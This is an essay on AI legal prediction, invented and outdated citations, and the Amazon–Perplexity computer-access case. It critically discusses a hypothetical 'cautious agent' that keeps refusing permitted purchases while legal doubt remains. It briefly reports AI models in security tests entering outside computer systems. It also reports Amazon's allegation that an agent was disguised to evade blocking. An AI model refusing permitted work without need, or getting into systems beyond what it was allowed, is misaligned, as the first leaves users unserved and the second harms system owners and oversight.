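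One justice, the referee, prepares each case and drafts the decision, but the court usually keeps her name secret. It does publish which subjects each justice handles, so Engel used keywords and a language model to infer the referee from the subject of the case. He was right in 78% of the cases where he could check.

Whether a complaint succeeded on its merits was not associated with which party had nominated the referee. This is a notable contrast with the United States, given that political parties openly choose these justices. The result may partly reflect the two-thirds majority that every candidate needs. Unpublished cases could differ, and errors in identifying the referee would hide a small effect.

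### Forecasts of courts outside the United States

Nikolaos Aletras and three co-authors (2016) reported the best-known result for a court outside the United States. Their model classified 584 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, half of which involved violations, with 79% accuracy. The researchers had no access to the original applications, so they used text from the published judgments, which judges write after reaching a decision. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) also used final judgments as input.

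Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling (2020) used a similar method to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 75% accuracy. When they trained on older cases and tested on later ones, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. A model given only the judges' surnames reached 65%. Medvedeva and Pauline McBride later surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded that only about 7% actually predicted them. Medvedeva and other colleagues also built a data set from documents that the court publishes while a case is pending, so the text predates the judgment.

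Steging and Zbiegień trained a model on human rights cases from before 2015 and tested it on later cases about the right to a fair trial. They used a score on which 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. With the labels researchers normally use, the model scored 14 on ordinary cases and −5 on the 34 cases from the court's Grand Chamber, its highest panel. It scored this low even with the advantage of facts written after the ruling. Always guessing "violation" would have been right in 70% of the ordinary cases.

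The court's own reasoning also makes its rulings harder to predict. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) notes that when judges apply a state's duty to protect people, they may stress the authorities' failures and find a violation, or stress their efforts and find none.

Work on Chinese courts uses much larger samples. CAIL2018, a widely used data set, contains more than 2.6 million criminal cases, and models infer the charge, the relevant statute and the prison term from a description of the facts. The descriptions come from the judgments, so they have the same fault. Chinese courts also convict more than 99% of defendants, so the verdict is almost never in doubt. A model that matches ordinary thefts to the theft statute may be useful to a clerk, but this does not show that it can predict how a court will answer a new legal question.

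### France's ban on profiling judges

Running Medvedeva's surname test on French judges would be legally risky. Article 33 of France's Law 2019-222, passed in March 2019, forbids reusing the identity of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Forecasting how a court will rule remains legal if it doesn't involve using the judges' identities in this way.

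The law followed a dispute over this kind of comparison. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty published figures showing that individual French judges differed widely in how often they rejected appeals against deportation orders. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban in 2019, accepting that profiling could put pressure on judges and encourage litigants to choose a court strategically. Supporters add that French panels deliberate in secret, so a presiding judge's record may include decisions she voted against.

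That last argument works for panels but doesn't apply to judges who sit alone. The worry about choosing courts is reasonable too, though experienced local lawyers already know which judges are strict, and the ban mostly disadvantages people who can't hire them. The strongest objection to the ban is that it hides arbitrary rulings. If two judges in the same court hear similar deportation cases and one rejects twice as many appeals, the public has good reason to want to know. Allowing research while banning commercial profiles would have addressed much of the concern about litigation strategy with less harm.

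France's ban on comparing individual judges would hardly affect an agent that has to decide whether an action is lawful, because the agent should predict how the court as an institution would rule anyway. But the agent's developer could commit a crime in France by comparing judges to check whether a prediction depends on which judge decides the case.

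## Outdated and invented law in AI systems

A language model that forecasts a ruling has to identify the statutes and decisions the court would apply. It can get them wrong if the law changed after its training ended. Before January 1, 2025, a German tenant had to send a signed letter to object to a landlord's notice, but since then an email has been enough. A model trained only on texts from before the change would have seen many statements of the old rule and none of the new one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes a test question about a tenant who sent such an email in February 2025.

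A model can also rely on an overruled case, even one overruled long before its training ended. Overruling a case doesn't change the text of the old opinion, and decades of other documents may cite it with approval. Models can identify *Roe v. Wade* as overruled because so many people wrote about its end, but hardly anyone writes about an appeals court abandoning a minor precedent.

A language model writes by predicting likely words, so it sometimes invents a case with a plausible name, volume and page number. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an argument that such errors persist because training and tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty.

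Finally, a model may cite a real authority for a point it doesn't support, for example after finding a case on the right subject and guessing the holding. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a brief that cited a real Pennsylvania decision as authority on how precisely a plaintiff must identify defamatory words, though the decision doesn't discuss that question.

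| Error | Does the source exist? | Does it say what the model claims? | Is it still the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | No | – | – |
| Real authority misdescribed | Yes | No | – |
| Overruled case | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amended or repealed statute | Yes | Yes, in an old version | No |

Anyone can detect an invented case by looking it up and a misdescribed one by reading it. An accurately described case that has been overruled passes both checks, so the reader has to find another document to learn that it is no longer good law. The same is true of an amended statute if the reader checks an old copy.

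### Invented law has become rarer

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that general-purpose models gave false answers to questions about US court cases 58% to 88% of the time. Legal publishers were by then selling tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a database and the model answers from the results. Some publishers advertised these tools as free of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations 17% to 33% of the time.

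Those models are now several generations old. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. In the earliest versions, about 25% of the citations were invented or had the wrong case name. The figure fell to 1.23% in mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer versions also put more citations in each document, so there are more to check.

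Current models still differ greatly in legal knowledge. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions taken from Thai court decisions and marked the answers out of 10 with the Thai Bar Council's rubric. With a tool for searching the statutes, the best model scored 7.78, and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored 6.39. Without the tool, only five open-weight models recalled any Thai law.

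Unsupported claims are still common in answers based on retrieved text. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight systems, using models up to GPT-5, on the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%. Longer answers are more likely to be counted, because they contain more claims. One GPT-5 system had an unsupported claim in 20% of its answers about data protection, but those answers averaged 18 claims each, and only 1.5% of the claims were unsupported. The figures are also rough, because a stricter count, limited to claims that the evidence contradicts, was higher than the broad count for several systems, which should never happen.

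Models also often choose an authority when none of those available fits. *Commit or Abstain?* took 1,670 questions about what a cited case had held and replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. The models could answer "none of these", but six general language models still picked a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time. Among specialised decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text, the most cautious picked a wrong holding 30% of the time, but it also rejected 26% of correct holdings. The general models were mostly small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better.

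### Counting invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. An earlier version of the page listed 1,352. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

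The total is a count of detected cases, not an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Somebody has to notice the problem, the judge has to write about it, and Charlotin has to find the decision, which is easier in the United States than in countries with less accessible court records. Calculating a rate would also require the number of filings written with AI, which nobody knows. The database would cover about 1% of 200,000 such filings, but only about 0.01% of 20 million. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

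According to *Commit or Abstain?*, 933 of the 2,203 matters the database listed in October involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Outdated law is much less likely to appear in the database, because lawyers cited overruled cases long before AI and a judge who comes across one has little reason to suspect a model.

### Whether models notice that the law has changed

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later one overruled the earlier. The models were given the full text of the later decision and had to name every case it overruled. Naming only one of the two overruled in *Payne v. Tennessee* counted as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954 but only 35% on the 17 from before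 1882.

The researchers then gave the models the names of both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 scored 75%, wrongly answering no in 55 cases. Gemini fell to 42%, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. Gemini had named the overruled case far more than 42% of the time, so its score here seems to reflect how it responded to the question as well as what it understood.

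Newer models would probably do better, but the test was easier than real work in one important way, because the models were given the overruling decision. An agent that has found only the old case must first find out that a newer one exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites recent research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

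Later courts also weaken precedents without overruling them, for example by criticising them or limiting them to their facts. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models could sort 239 examples of how a later court treated an earlier case into five categories. The best model got 79% right, but it missed nine of the 30 precedents that were no longer valid.

Prior and colleagues wrote 115 questions about German statutory provisions amended after November 1, 2024, when the models they tested had already finished training. Working from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right result on 40% of the questions, and its reasoning was never fully correct. Guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right. The model probably did worse because the researchers designed the questions so that the old law would give the wrong answer.

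The models had instructions to indicate when they had too little information to answer. ChatGPT-5.1 never did so, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 22 times. Both models are now old. A newer model's training data will include the amendments they missed, but not changes made after its own training.

### Searching for current law

Web access raised the share of correct results on the amended German provisions from 40% to 47% for ChatGPT-5.1 and from 24% to 63% for Claude. Prior and colleagues did better by extracting the date of the events from each question and searching only the versions of the statutes in force on that date. Both models then got 83% to 87% of the results right, though their reasoning was fully correct only about half the time. On questions about older versions of the law, web search worked better when the events were recent, probably because it tends to find the current text.

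Retrieval can make answers worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes work by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers. Stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models. In the Thai tests, a search tool improved the scores of 27 models and lowered those of the other six.

A model can also go wrong by applying the current text of a law to an older case. In 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court decided that a dead woman's sister could not claim her old-age payment, because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that reads today's statute would misjudge the case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that about half of 156,650 Thai decisions cite law that has since changed. Reading the current text lowered models' scores by an average of 0.45 points out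 of 10 when the rule itself had changed, but did not lower them when only the wording had.

They also reviewed 53 legal benchmarks and concluded that none grades a model on using the right version of the law. That conclusion seems too strong, since Prior and colleagues graded models on this. *LexKairos* (2026) also tests whether models can identify which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date.

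An agent judging its user's past conduct needs the statute as it stood when the user acted, because legislatures usually change the law only for the future. It also needs the latest interpretation of that old text, because courts usually apply new rulings to earlier conduct. A filter that hid everything published after the user acted would keep the right version of the statute but hide later rulings on what it means.

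The agent should also give the date up to which it has checked the law, as in "legal as of December 1, 2026," so the user can judge when a new check may be needed. Using the date of the answer is misleading if the agent's sources are a year older.

### Citators and second opinions

Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a *citator*, a service that tracks how later decisions treat the case and flags negative treatment, such as overruling or criticism. The best known, Shepard's and KeyCite, employ legal editors and require paid subscriptions. Demir and Canbaz cite studies from 2000 and 2018 in which the main services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. The non-profit Free Law Project (2025) is developing a free citator, and began by testing whether AI can recognise when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another.

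A citator doesn't check whether a case supports the point it is cited for. It may also miss that a precedent has lost its basis if no court has said so. For example, the circuit decisions that upheld the EEOC's early right-to-sue notices rested on *Chevron*. *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* but did not overrule those decisions by name, so an agent has to read their reasoning to see that they have become weaker.

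A second model can check the first one's citations. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs, and a GPT-5 agent with search tools caught 84% of them, but its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its alarms were false. The planted errors did not include overruled cases. In *Commit or Abstain?*, accepting an answer only when two models agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% of the questions to 9.4%, but raised the share sent to a human unnecessarily from 3% to 12.7%. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the law is current, because two models trained at about the same time may both have missed the same change.

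### A sound forecast from the wrong law

A model trained before *Loper Bright* could have correctly forecast how judges would rule on a new regulation under *Chevron*. After that decision, the forecast would still have looked well reasoned, but it would have relied on a test that courts no longer used.

The training data of today's models covers *Loper Bright*, but a model whose training ended in July 2026 would have no information about the August ruling in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity unless it searched. It would also lack the First Circuit's ruling that month on late petitions to the Tax Court. A taxpayer in Boston who asked it about late petitions would read that her circuit had not decided the question, and would get a forecast instead of the binding answer.

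The model's stated confidence does not show whether it is relying on outdated law, because that confidence depends on how clearly the old law answers the question. Rewording the question can expose an unstable interpretation, but it will not expose outdated law if the model was trained only on the old rule, because the model will apply that rule every time.

The agent can allow for changes in the law that it doesn't know about. Suppose it is 95% sure that some conduct is legal under the law it knows, but there is a 10% chance that the relevant law has changed since its training. If the conduct has only a 20% chance of being legal under the changed law, the overall probability that it is legal is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 88%. An agent that refuses whenever the chance of illegality is above 10% should then refuse, although it would not have refused based on the 95% estimate alone.

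A search can restore much of that confidence. If a search that would find nine out of ten such changes finds none, the chance of an unnoticed change falls from 10% to about 1%, and the probability that the conduct is legal rises to about 94%. The agent could then go ahead.

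## Computer-access law and AI agents: a case study

Within nine months, Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity led to a binding answer, at least in part of the country, to a previously unanswered legal question. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store, but Perplexity kept letting customers use it there. The main question was whether this violated the federal law against hacking.

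### Access "without authorization"

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Congress passed the law to stop hackers and in 1996 extended it to any "protected computer". That term includes computers used in interstate commerce, so it covers nearly everything connected to the internet. A violation can be a crime, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 within a year can also sue.

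Congress did not define "authorization". This hardly mattered for a military computer that outsiders had no legitimate reason to use. But a shopping site invites the public in, gives customers accounts, and sets terms that few of them read. If a customer lets somebody else use her account and the site objects, the statute doesn't specify whose permission counts. It also doesn't specify whether a site can withdraw permission with a letter or a clause in its terms, or only with a technical barrier such as a password. If courts read "without authorization" broadly, many people who break a website's rules would be criminals.

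### The law before AI agents

Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place. Facebook users gave it permission to use their accounts, and it used them partly to promote itself. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook, so its access after the letter was unlawful. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court applied this reasoning to AI agents until Amazon sued.

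The Supreme Court read the statute more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, against his department's policy. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to look up licence plates and the policy limited only his reasons for doing so. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the Court left open, in a footnote, whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies can too.

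In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a company had collected data from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and LinkedIn had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit found a serious question whether the ban on access "without authorization" applies to public pages at all. That was enough for a preliminary injunction in hiQ's favour, but it wasn't a final answer. (The trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.)

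Together, these decisions suggested that a website's objection matters a lot for pages behind a password and little for public pages. Amazon accounts require a password, which favoured Amazon. But the customer owns the account and is entitled to shop there, so Perplexity had an argument under *Van Buren*.

The law professor Orin Kerr has argued since 2016 that courts should adopt an agency test when people share an account. Under this test, someone who uses another person's password has authorization if and only if she acts as that person's agent. Kerr restated the test in June 2026 in Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*. He once gave his assistant the password to a Gmail account and asked her to collect his students' assignments, and he says that legally "she was me". In another of his examples, a man named Rich bought a password for the LendingTree website from an employee of one of its customers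 and used it to make money for himself. Kerr sees no difference between Rich and someone who had stolen the password.

Kerr's test fits ordinary life well, and it would allow the Assistant to buy what its user asked for. It is harder to apply to a company that serves both its users and itself, as Power did. A Ninth Circuit panel also couldn't simply adopt the test, because *Power Ventures* required the website's permission as well as the user's. In 2025 a forecaster should have treated the test as a good argument which judges might draw on, but not as the law.

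### The lawsuit, the injunction and the stay

Amazon sued Perplexity in a San Francisco federal court on November 4, 2025. Amazon argued in its complaint that a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying. Much of the dispute concerned the *user-agent string*, a line of text that a program can send to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to send one that identified the Assistant, and Amazon said it needed such a string to block the Assistant. Amazon blocked the Assistant at first, but alleged that Perplexity then disguised it.

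Three hypothetical law-following agents work the same way as the Assistant. They belong to a different company, which received the same letter from Amazon but is not part of the lawsuit. A customer in California asks each of them to buy batteries from Amazon. The *latest-ruling agent* does whatever the most recent decision on the subject allows. The *forecasting agent* predicts how the Ninth Circuit would rule, and buys the batteries if it thinks the purchase is more likely legal than not. The *cautious agent* refuses while real doubt remains.

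In November 2025, all three would have refused. The closest binding decision, *Power Ventures*, involved a company that kept using customers' accounts after the website objected. A careful forecaster would also have noticed *Van Buren* and *Oracle v. Rimini* (2018). In *Rimini*, the Ninth Circuit found that a company did not violate California's computer-crime statute by using automated tools to download files for Oracle's customers. Oracle's terms banned the tools, but the customers were entitled to the files. Even with these cases, Amazon was more likely to win.

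On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in a short order that relied on *Power Ventures*. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, McCarthy (2026) wrote that people familiar with the CFAA might have expected this outcome, though he thought the reasoning was very poor. An expected result should hardly change a forecast, but the thin reasoning mattered more because it gave the appeals judges little to agree with.

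The latest-ruling agent now had to follow a decision about an AI shopping agent. It would have refused nationwide, even though Chesney's order applied to Perplexity and no other judge had to accept her view of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried that a single trial judge could have this effect.

Two Ninth Circuit judges suspended the injunction on March 17, the day it was due to take effect, so it never came into force, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. If it had, the Assistant would have had to stop shopping on Amazon, even if Perplexity was likely to win its appeal.

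The stay was only modest evidence of how the appeal would turn out. Judges who suspend an order for an entire appeal normally think the appeal has a fair chance, but they may also grant a short pause to give themselves time. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported that the judges would examine the matter more closely later. The forecasting agent might have raised its estimate of Perplexity's chances slightly, but not enough to buy the batteries.

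The latest-ruling agent's instructions also don't specify whether the stay counts as a ruling. If any court order counts, the agent starts shopping on March 17, though no judge has found that shopping is legal. If only decisions about the statute's meaning count, Chesney's is still the latest and the agent keeps refusing.

### The appeal

Amazon's best argument was based on *Power Ventures*. In April it told the Ninth Circuit that the Assistant was "a textbook violation", according to Konnath (2026), in *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Amazon also had a reasonable complaint about fairness. In a public statement, it compared the Assistant to food delivery apps, which work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Because Perplexity refused to identify the Assistant, Amazon couldn't decide whether to serve it. But this is mostly an argument about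 how businesses should treat each other, and one business can treat another unfairly without illegally accessing its computers. Wu adds that Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' websites.

Perplexity replied that the Assistant was no different from a browser. Safari can fill in a customer's address and card number at Amazon's checkout, and nobody would think that Apple has accessed Amazon's computers.

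The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed a joint brief supporting Perplexity as *amici curiae*, outsiders who offer a court their views. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed another with Mozilla and others. The Knight Institute was concerned about journalists and researchers who study online platforms with tools that automate a user's access to her own information. This is a serious objection to Amazon's reading, because if a letter from the website is enough to make using such a tool a crime, companies can use the CFAA to stop people from investigating them. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers also filed briefs, so the judges knew the decision would matter far beyond one shopping agent.

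Swift (2026), in *Amazon, Perplexity case a test of ability to fit agentic AI*, reported that the judges at the June 11 hearing asked whether they should resolve the statute's ambiguity in Perplexity's favour. Riley (2026), in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, described one judge's concern about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction. After this hearing, a forecaster could reasonably have made Perplexity a slight favourite, although judges sometimes ask hard questions of the side they end up supporting. The forecasting agent would then have bought the batteries.

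Kerr wrote about the case eight days later but didn't predict which side would win. He thought a big issue was whether a shopping account is a "gate". In earlier cases the password had protected private messages or a sensitive database, whereas many shops use accounts mainly to keep track of customers.

### The August ruling

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction without deciding Kerr's question. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a panel of three, began with the statute's wording, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. That word covers people and companies, and the Assistant is neither. Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

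The judges then had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer was using the Assistant to access Amazon. They followed *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court had described "access" as entering a computer system. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the panel's account of how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots in the customer's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. But on the evidence the judges had, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the customer enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

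A panel can't overrule *Power Ventures*, but this one concluded that the case didn't bind it on the question of access. The judges thought the earlier court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook, and had focused on whether Power had permission. Amazon therefore had to prove that Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers before permission became an issue.

The panel also relied on lenity, the rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The judges feared that, on Amazon's reading, customers could be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding a crime for asking for help with their shopping. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

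The argument about "whoever" is weaker than it seems, because a hacker's software isn't a person either. The deciding fact was that the Assistant runs on the customer's own computer. Wu objects that this is a poor long-term test, since AI companies increasingly run agents on their own machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. Two agents could buy the same batteries for the same customer, yet the ruling would clearly cover only the one running on the customer's computer. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the decision to encourage developers to build agents that work through the user's browser.

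Wu would use something close to Kerr's test instead. A company whose agent is doing a task for the user should share the user's permission, unless the website's operator shows that the company used the visit for its own purposes. This test seems to capture what is wrong with hacking better than one based on a computer's location. But it would be harder to apply, because the operator can't see what the user asked the agent to do.

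The judges limited their decision, stating, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They considered only what "access" means for the Assistant's dealings with Amazon, on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or whether, on different facts, it might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's servers.

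### Three agents and one question

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on September 10, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The refusal leaves the panel's reading of the statute binding throughout the circuit, though it doesn't mean the other judges agree with the panel.

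The table shows what each agent would have done about the batteries if it had considered only the CFAA. The percentages roughly illustrate what a careful forecaster might have thought, and hindsight makes it easy to set them too close to the result.

| Date | Chance that the Ninth Circuit would find the purchase legal | Latest-ruling agent | Forecasting agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
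| November 4, 2025: lawsuit | 35% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| March 9, 2026: injunction | 35% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| March 17: stay | 40% | Depends on what counts as a ruling | Refuses | Refuses |
| June 11: hearing | 60% | Depends on what counts as a ruling | Buys | Refuses |
| August 4: panel decision | 93% | Buys | Buys | Refuses while a rehearing is possible |
| September 10: no rehearing | 97% | Buys | Buys | Buys |

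If the latest-ruling agent ignored the stay, the forecasting agent was less than eight weeks ahead of it. For the first seven months, forecasting gave the same answer as following precedent. Because courts treat a ruling as stating what the statute meant all along, the purchases that all three agents refused to make in the winter were probably legal under the CFAA. The customer lost very little, since she could order a packet of batteries herself in a minute, but a blind customer who relies on an agent to use websites would have lost much more.

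A forecaster could also have predicted the winner for the wrong reason. Wu notes that courts and scholars had rarely argued about *who* accesses a computer, because nearly all the disputes were about permission. Someone who expected Perplexity to win on Kerr's test, or because a shopping account isn't a gate, would have been right about the result but would have expected the ruling to protect agents that run on their developers' own servers, which it may not do.

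### What the ruling left open

The customer's legal position is still uncertain. If she is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon could in principle sue her under the CFAA, and the panel didn't decide whether she has permission to access it with a tool that Amazon has banned. Wu argues that *Van Buren* protects her, because her account is valid and Amazon objects only to how she uses it. That is probably right, especially since the judges were so reluctant to treat customers as criminals. But the decision was about Perplexity, so an agent that told her "the court said this is legal" would be overstating it.

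California's computer-crime statute adds doubt because it also covers *causing* someone's computer to be accessed, which could describe a company that sends an agent its instructions. The panel thought the customer was still the relevant person. But on state law, the panel can only predict how California's highest court would rule, and the state's courts are free to disagree. If the agent is 97% sure about the federal statute but only 85% sure about the state one, the chance that the purchase violates neither is at most 85%, and about 82% if the two questions are independent.

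Other circuits don't have to follow the decision either. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. In Delaware, the airline Ryanair sued Booking Holdings for collecting data from the part of its website behind a login. Booking's defence, similar to Perplexity's, was that the CFAA applies only to whoever does the accessing, but a federal trial court let the claim go ahead. An agent working for a customer in Delaware would have to predict afresh how the courts there would rule.

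In summer 2026, AI models undergoing security tests entered outside computer systems. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) described a debate about who is liable when an AI system hacks somebody on its own. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only intentional access, and it is unclear whether anyone had that intent if no person chose the target.

Contract law may matter more to ordinary shoppers. The panel said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. According to IAPP's *Amazon, Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, those terms apply to customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", and not to companies like Perplexity. Amazon at first suspended some customers' accounts, then changed its mind.

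Amazon may also have claims in tort. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG, and Ticketmaster still won on several legal theories. He thinks courts may now have to examine how much each AI company does for its users, and that a company becomes responsible past some "invisible line." Developers can't know whether their agents cross that line until courts decide where it is.

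Amazon has already changed its approach. On September 21, 2026, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, and it says that Perplexity's own servers contradict what the company told the judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and begun telling Muse's users that unauthorized agents violate the conditions they agreed to. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

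A customer who has seen that message can hardly claim she didn't know the rule. Whether a law-following agent should refuse to buy batteries for her depends on whether its designers count a breach of contract as breaking the law. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about criminal, constitutional and tort law, so an agent built on their priorities might warn her that she could lose her account and then buy them.

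The accusation about the servers could also reopen the hacking claim. The panel ruled on the evidence available before trial. If Amazon proves that Perplexity's servers did more than the judges believed, Chesney could find that Perplexity itself accessed the store without contradicting the Ninth Circuit. An agent that had stored the August decision as "AI shopping agents are legal" would then be wrong about the Assistant.

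## Rules for acting before a court has spoken

The cautious agent in the Amazon dispute refused for ten months to buy batteries that it could probably have bought legally. Ronald Dworkin thought citizens have no duty to be so careful. His June 1968 essay *On Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience* discussed Americans who refused to be drafted for the Vietnam War. Some of them argued that the draft was unconstitutional, partly because Congress had never declared war, and many lawyers took the argument seriously. Dworkin asked what someone should do when the law is doubtful but he believes it is on his side.

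### Dworkin on doubtful law

Dworkin considered three ways a citizen could act when the law is unsettled. He could assume the law forbids what he wants to do, obey it, and campaign to change it. He could follow his own reading until the highest court with authority over the question rules against him, and then obey. Or he could follow his own reading even after that ruling, provided he honestly takes the ruling into account as a precedent.

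Dworkin rejected the rule that people should assume the worst and obey a law whose validity is uncertain, because the law would suffer if everybody followed that rule. He argued that disobedience gives courts a chance to examine such laws, and that judges learn from the disputes that follow. He also denied that disobedience is unfair to other citizens, since someone who acts on his own judgment when there are plausible arguments on both sides isn't claiming to be above the law.

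Dworkin thought that citizens owe allegiance to the law, not to any official's opinion of it. He therefore rejected automatic obedience to the highest court, which can be wrong. In 1940 the Supreme Court let schools force pupils to salute the flag, and in 1943 it reversed itself. In Dworkin's view, a pupil who still refused to salute in 1941 had read the Constitution better than the justices had.

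He thought the government should be lenient toward dissenters when it can. In a passage reprinted in The New York Review of Books' *Ronald Dworkin (1931–2013)* (2013), he saw no evidence that society "will collapse if it tolerates some" disobedience. But he made an exception for laws that protect other people's rights. An official who blocks a Black girl from entering a school may sincerely believe that the desegregation law is invalid, but if the government tolerates him, it fails to protect the girl's rights.

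One objection is that people judge their own cases poorly and tend to find a law doubtful when it stops them from doing what they want. Another is that courts exist partly to end disagreements. Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer argued in 1997 that law can't do this if everyone who disagrees with a final ruling may ignore it. Their argument seems right for most disputes, but less so when a ruling requires people to violate their conscience, the kind of case Dworkin cared about most.

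His argument is weaker for an AI agent, which may have no conscience to violate. A million copies of one model all rejecting a Supreme Court decision would also damage the authority of courts more than a few thousand draft resisters do. But his case against assuming the worst still applies, because the agent's users have consciences and projects, and an agent that refused at the first sign of doubt would obstruct them.

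### Five rules for an agent

An agent could refuse to act whenever the law is in doubt. It could act if the action is more likely legal than not, or weigh the expected costs and benefits. It could follow what it considers the best reading of the law, as the citizen in Dworkin's account does. Or it could seek an authoritative answer before acting.

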